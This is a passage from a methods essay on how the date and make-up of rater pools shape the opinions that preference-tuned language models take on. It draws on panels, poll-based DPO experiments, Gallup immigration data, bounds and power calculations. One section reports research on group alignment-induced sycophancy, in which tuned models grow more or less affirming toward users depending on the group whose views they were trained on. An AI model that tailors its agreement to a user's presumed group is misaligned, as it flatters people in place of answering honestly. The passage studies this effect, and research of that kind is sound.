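PRISM-X comes closest to such a panel. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed the 530 returning participants their own 2023 descriptions of good AI behaviour. 92% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences, though 47% made edits, mostly small. Meanwhile, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. The wish for personalised guidance was the only theme in the descriptions that became significantly more common, rising from 42.2%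 to 49.8%.

People's general wishes for a chatbot seem to change slowly, even when they start using one much more. But agreeing with one's own old statement is easier than giving the same rating twice without seeing the first one. Someone can also change their mind about immigration while still wanting polite and honest answers. The jump in use also matters for the matched pools described above, because people with the same age, nationality and schooling as the 2023 raters now have far more experience of AI.

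About two thirds of the original participants did not return, and those who did may differ from the rest. Since PRISM has everyone's ratings from 2023, a researcher could check whether the two groups differed at the start, but not whether they changed differently afterwards. Returning raters may also remember items or get better at the task. Keswani and colleagues saw judgments shift within two weeks for reasons of this kind.

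A developer can learn more by recruiting a fresh pool of the same ages alongside the panel. The fresh pool lets the developer measure the change among people of a fixed age, which is the other sum that Fosse showed researchers can estimate without extra assumptions.

To remove ageing from the panel's result, the researcher needs a comparison group that aged in the same way but did not go through the same events. Dinas and Stoker (2014), in *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis*, develop this idea for effects of birth year by asking whether American women who grew up before women won the vote in 1920 voted less in later life. Comparing these women only with younger women is misleading, because older people vote more. So they take the gap between older and younger women and subtract the corresponding gap among men, who could vote all along. This removes the effect of ageing if age affects men's and women's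 turnout equally.

A similar subtraction could work for raters if a panel of Americans and a panel of Canadians judged the same answers about US border policy in 2024 and again in 2025. Subtracting the Canadians' change from the Americans' would remove the effects of ageing and practice, if both affect the two panels equally. It would also remove the effect of any event that shifted opinion in both countries by the same amount, so the result would cover only the American part of the period effect.

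### Tuning identical models on polls from different years

All of these designs measure ratings. To see the effect on a model, researchers can build the feedback from opinion polls instead of hiring raters. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this for demographic groups in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, starting from the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected. The conversion has four steps.

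1. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rewrote each question as a message of one or two sentences that a user might send. The message raises the topic without expressing an opinion or listing the options.
2. For each answer option, the same model wrote replies of two to five sentences that argue for that option without hedging.
3. The model then classified the replies, and the researchers discarded any that refused or stayed neutral. They dropped questions that had no replies left for one of the options, which reduced 1,506 questions to 1,330.
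4. For each demographic group, a reply supporting the group's most common answer became the preferred one, and a reply supporting any other option became the rejected one. Each group received 30 such pairs per question.

As an invented example, a question about whether immigration should rise, fall or stay the same might become "I keep hearing arguments about how many people should be allowed to move here. Where do you come down on it?" The replies would argue for each of the three positions.

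Zhao and colleagues kept about a fifth of the questions for testing and trained only on questions where the groups being compared had different most common answers (939 for Democrats and Republicans). They tuned four small models separately for each of 13 groups. Before tuning, on test questions where groups differed, a model picked the target group's most common answer 29.1% of the time and another group's equally often. After DPO, those figures were 40.6% and 28.0%. A drift towards popular answers would have raised both figures, so it could not explain the gain.

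The same method would work for dates if the poll asked the same question in several years. Researchers would build one set of pairs from everyone's answers in 2021 and another from everyone's answers in 2024, then one from young respondents' answers in each year. Only the "preferred" and "rejected" labels would differ between the four sets. Comparing models tuned on the two general sets would give the period effect, and comparing models tuned on the young and general sets from the same year would give the population effect of age. Zhao and colleagues defined their 13 groups by politics, gender, education, income and marital status, so the age comparison would also be new.

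Using only the most common answer would be a mistake, because opinion can move a long way without changing which answer comes first. The share of Americans who told Gallup that immigration is a good thing fell from 75% in 2021 to 64% in 2024, but "good thing" was the most common answer in both years, so both years would produce identical pairs. This method would also exaggerate small differences. In 2021, 35% wanted immigration kept at its present level and 33% wanted it increased, so a two-point lead would decide all 30 pairs.

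A simple remedy is to prefer each reply as often as people chose the matching answer. In 2021, 75% called immigration a good thing and 21% a bad thing, which gives a reward gap of ln(75/21), or 1.27, between the two replies under the formula described earlier. The 2024 split of 64 to 32 gives a gap of 0.69, so the two sets of feedback would now train a model differently.

Researchers could also skip preference pairs and train a model to reproduce the full spread of answers. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, gave models a survey question with a description of a group, and trained them to make the probabilities of the option letters match that group's answers. The quantity that training reduces is

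loss = Σ (survey share) × ln(survey share / model's probability)

summed over the options and averaged over questions and groups. It is zero when the two match exactly, and large when the model gives a low probability to an answer that many people chose. Training cut the distance between the models' and people's answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternatives they tried. The improvement carried over to topics and surveys the models had not seen in training.

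Suh and colleagues trained models on 3,229 questions from waves 61 to 132 of Pew's panel and tested them on 133 from the General Social Survey. A researcher could sort the questions by date, but only those that the pollsters repeated in the same words can show an effect of the year. The models learned to answer for a group named in the prompt. Training meant to change a model's default opinion would have to leave the group out of the prompt.

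Any experiment of this kind assumes that raters prefer replies that agree with their own survey answers, but many may not. A person who wants less immigration could still prefer a balanced reply to one that argues their case. Bhatia and colleagues also found that the two replies in ordinary preference pairs rarely take different sides. The result is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much of their opinions real raters could pass on to a model.

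Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between groups could be chance. They suggest building sets from respondents divided at random. Two models tuned on random halves of the same poll should differ only by chance, so the gap between them is a baseline for the difference between 2021 and 2024. Zhao and colleagues also started from models that had already been through post-training, with feedback of unknown date. Starting from a base model with one shared SFT stage would be cleaner. Repeating the experiment on talkie and its modern twin would show how much the same labels matter when the pretraining text differs by a century.

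These studies also need to check for side effects of tuning. Zhao and colleagues also had their models respond to Reddit posts whose authors other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Models tuned on Democrats' answers became more affirming towards these authors, and models tuned on Republicans' answers became less so, even though the posts gave almost no clue to anyone's politics. If a set of pairs from one year changes a model's general manner, part of the change in its survey answers may reflect its manner rather than its opinions.

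### Questions where the trend and the skew disagree

Public opinion on same-sex relations became more liberal over time, and young and educated people were already more liberal than the rest. Newer feedback and younger raters would therefore push a model in the same direction, so questions on this topic can't separate the two effects. Questions on which the public moved away from the views of young graduates are much more useful.

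Immigration is the clearest case. Gallup has asked Americans since 1965 whether immigration should be kept at its present level, increased or decreased. The table gives the percentage who wanted it decreased.

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 31 | 55 | 30 | 29 |
| Aged 18–34 | – | 38 | – | 25 |
| Aged 55 or over | – | 63 | – | 31 |
| College graduates | 24–27 | 49 | – | 23 |
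| High school or less | 35 | 61 | – | 33 |
| Republicans | 57 | 88 | 48 | 48 |
| Democrats | 12 | 28 | – | 19 |

The 2021 breakdowns come from Gallup's *Americans Remain Divided on Preferred Immigration Levels*, which lists people with a postgraduate education (27%) separately from other graduates (24%). The 2024 figure for ages 18 to 34 is based on 145 people, so it could easily be off by eight points.

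Between 2021 and 2024, public opinion moved 24 points towards wanting less immigration. Young people and graduates were more favourable to immigration than the public as a whole throughout. So representative feedback from June 2024 should make a model's views on immigration more restrictive than those of the 2021 public, while feedback from young graduates in 2021 should make them less restrictive.

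When both causes act together, the date has the larger effect on this question. Graduates in June 2024 were at 49%, against 31% for the 2021 public. Even a pool made up entirely of Democrats, at 28%, would have been only slightly below the 2021 public. So if a model tuned on feedback from mid-2024 came out far less restrictive than the 2021 public, its American raters' own opinions could not explain that unless the raters were much more liberal than the average Democrat. Guidelines, AI feedback or the pretraining text would be better explanations.

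The reversal in 2025 allows a second test. The share of Americans wanting less immigration fell from 55% to 30% within a year, which Gallup links to the drop in illegal immigration and the suspension of refugee programmes. If date matters, feedback from similar rater pools in June 2024 and June 2025 should push a model in clearly different directions, whereas the two sets should agree if only rater demographics matter. The test needs feedback dated to within a few months, which few developers publish.

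From 2021 to 2024, the share wanting less immigration rose by 31 points among Republicans and 16 among Democrats. A mostly Democratic rater pool would therefore show a smaller period effect than the public. For the same reason, researchers should be wary of filling in the missing 2022 figure by assuming that everyone moved equally.

The question's "present level" meant something different each year, so someone could want less immigration in 2024 and no change in 2025 without changing their mind about the right number. Gallup's question about deporting all immigrants who are in the country illegally mostly avoids this problem. Support rose from 37% in 2019 to 47% in 2024, then fell to 38% in 2025. In 2024 it was about 28% among people aged 18 to 34 and 57% among those 55 or over.

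Policies on transgender people are a second example. Beshay (2025), in *Americans have grown more supportive of restrictions for trans people*, reports that between 2022 and 2025 support for requiring trans athletes to play on teams matching their sex at birth rose by 8 points, to 66%. Support for banning gender-transition care for minors rose by 10 points, to 56%, and support for protecting trans people from discrimination fell by 8, also to 56%. Young people again lean against the trend, relative to older people. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans are uncomfortable with transgender athletes on sports teams* (2026) reports that 60% of adults under 30 were uncomfortable with trans athletes competing on teams that don't match their birth sex, compared with 80% of those 65 or over. Here support for the athlete rule rose more among Democrats (from 37% to 45%) than among Republicans (from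 85% to 88%).

Questions on which date and rater pool would shift opinion in opposite directions can separate those two causes, but they can't separate the effect of the rater pool from that of the guidelines. An instruction to reject biased language could make a model less restrictive on both subjects, just as young raters would. Studies also have to compare a base model with its tuned version, because the base model may already lean one way. The questions that moved most in one poll will include some that moved partly by chance, so researchers should choose questions with one pollster's data and take the size of the trend from another's.

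### Stating a range when no assumption is safe

When a researcher has no good reason to believe that the raters resemble their age group, or that everyone's opinion moved equally, it is more honest to report the range of answers the data allow. Fosse and Winship do this for trends by putting bounds on the effects of ageing, events and birth year. The same approach works for the answers a representative 2022 pool would have given, had anyone recruited one.

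Suppose the 2022 raters were all under 65, and that after reweighting by age 58% of them preferred the liberal answer. People aged 65 or over make up about 22% of US adults. If nothing is known about their opinions, anywhere from none to all of them might have preferred that answer. The share of all adults who preferred it then lies between 0.78 × 58 = 45.2% and 45.2 + 22 = 67.2%. If a representative pool today gives 60%, the period effect is between −7.2 and +14.8 points, so its direction is unknown.

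A modest assumption greatly narrows the possible range of the period effect. Suppose 50% of the 2022 raters aged 50 to 64 preferred the liberal answer, and people over 65 were no more liberal than those raters. The public figure is then at most 45.2 + 0.22 × 50 = 56.2%, so the period effect is at least 3.8 points.

The calculation still assumes that the raters under 65 are typical of their ages. If they and the 50–64 group could each be off by up to 5 points in either direction, the range widens to between −1.2 and +18.7, and the direction is unknown again. This shows how far the raters must be trusted for the conclusion to hold. But bounds often include zero, so they may be of little help to a developer deciding whether to pay for new ratings.

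### How many ratings a study needs

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two pools. The usual standard is an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of ratings needed from each pool is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the difference, here 0.05, and p is the share of raters choosing an answer. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p at 0.5, where the uncertainty is greatest, n is about 1,570.

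Testing whether the population effect changed between two dates requires more ratings. The test compares two differences, so the chance errors of four cells add up and the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting a 5-point interaction requires about 3,140 ratings per cell, or 12,560 in total. Detecting a 2.5-point interaction would require more than 50,000 in total.

These figures assume independent ratings, one per person. Ratings by the same person tend to resemble one another, so each extra one adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of

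1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 ratings each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The two-pool comparison then needs about 4,550 ratings per pool, from 228 people, and the interaction about 9,100 per cell, from 456 people. This is cheaper in recruitment but not in ratings. The 20 ratings should also cover different items, because a result from two or three pairs may reflect their wording.

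A panel is more efficient because it compares each person with themselves. If 30% of people switch their answer between rounds, detecting a 5-point net change takes about 930 people, each rating twice. At that switching rate, a study like PRISM-X, with 530 returning participants, could have detected a change of about 6.6 points on a single repeated item.

Choosing questions on which opinion swung sharply would do the most to reduce the number of raters needed. If ratings moved as far as answers to Gallup's polling on immigration did between 2021 and 2024, about 63 people per date would be enough to detect the change. Detecting the 15-point difference between the two parties' shifts would take about 230 people in each of the four combinations of party and date. Ratings of chatbot answers will probably move less than poll answers, and if they moved half as far, these numbers would roughly quadruple.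 Even then, far fewer people would be needed than to detect a 5-point difference.

### What each cause predicts

The table shows what a researcher would see if one cause acted alone. "Opposed questions" are questions about US immigration, for which feedback is collected in 2021, 2024 and 2025.

| Design | Date | Rater pool | Guidelines | Pretraining text | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old answers rated again | Matched pool differs from the archive | Representative pool differs from matched pool | Similar raters differ under the new instructions | Ratings agree everywhere, and the base model already leans | The same judge model repeats its old ratings, and human raters differ from it |
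| Reweighting | Gap to an older poll remains | Gap shrinks, if the pool's relevant traits are on record | Gap remains | Ratings show no gap | No people to reweight |
| Panel | Same people change | Same people do not change | Ratings change only when the instructions do | No change | No change until the developer replaces the judge |
| Tuning on polls | Models differ by poll year | Models differ by age group | Not tested | All versions keep the base model's lean | All versions share the lean of the model that wrote the replies |
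| Opposed questions | Model becomes more restrictive, then less | Model stays less restrictive than the public | Model moves the way the instructions lean, in every year | Base model already gives the same answer | Model takes the judge's side, whatever the polls do |
| Bounds | Range for the period effect excludes zero | Range for the population effect excludes zero | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
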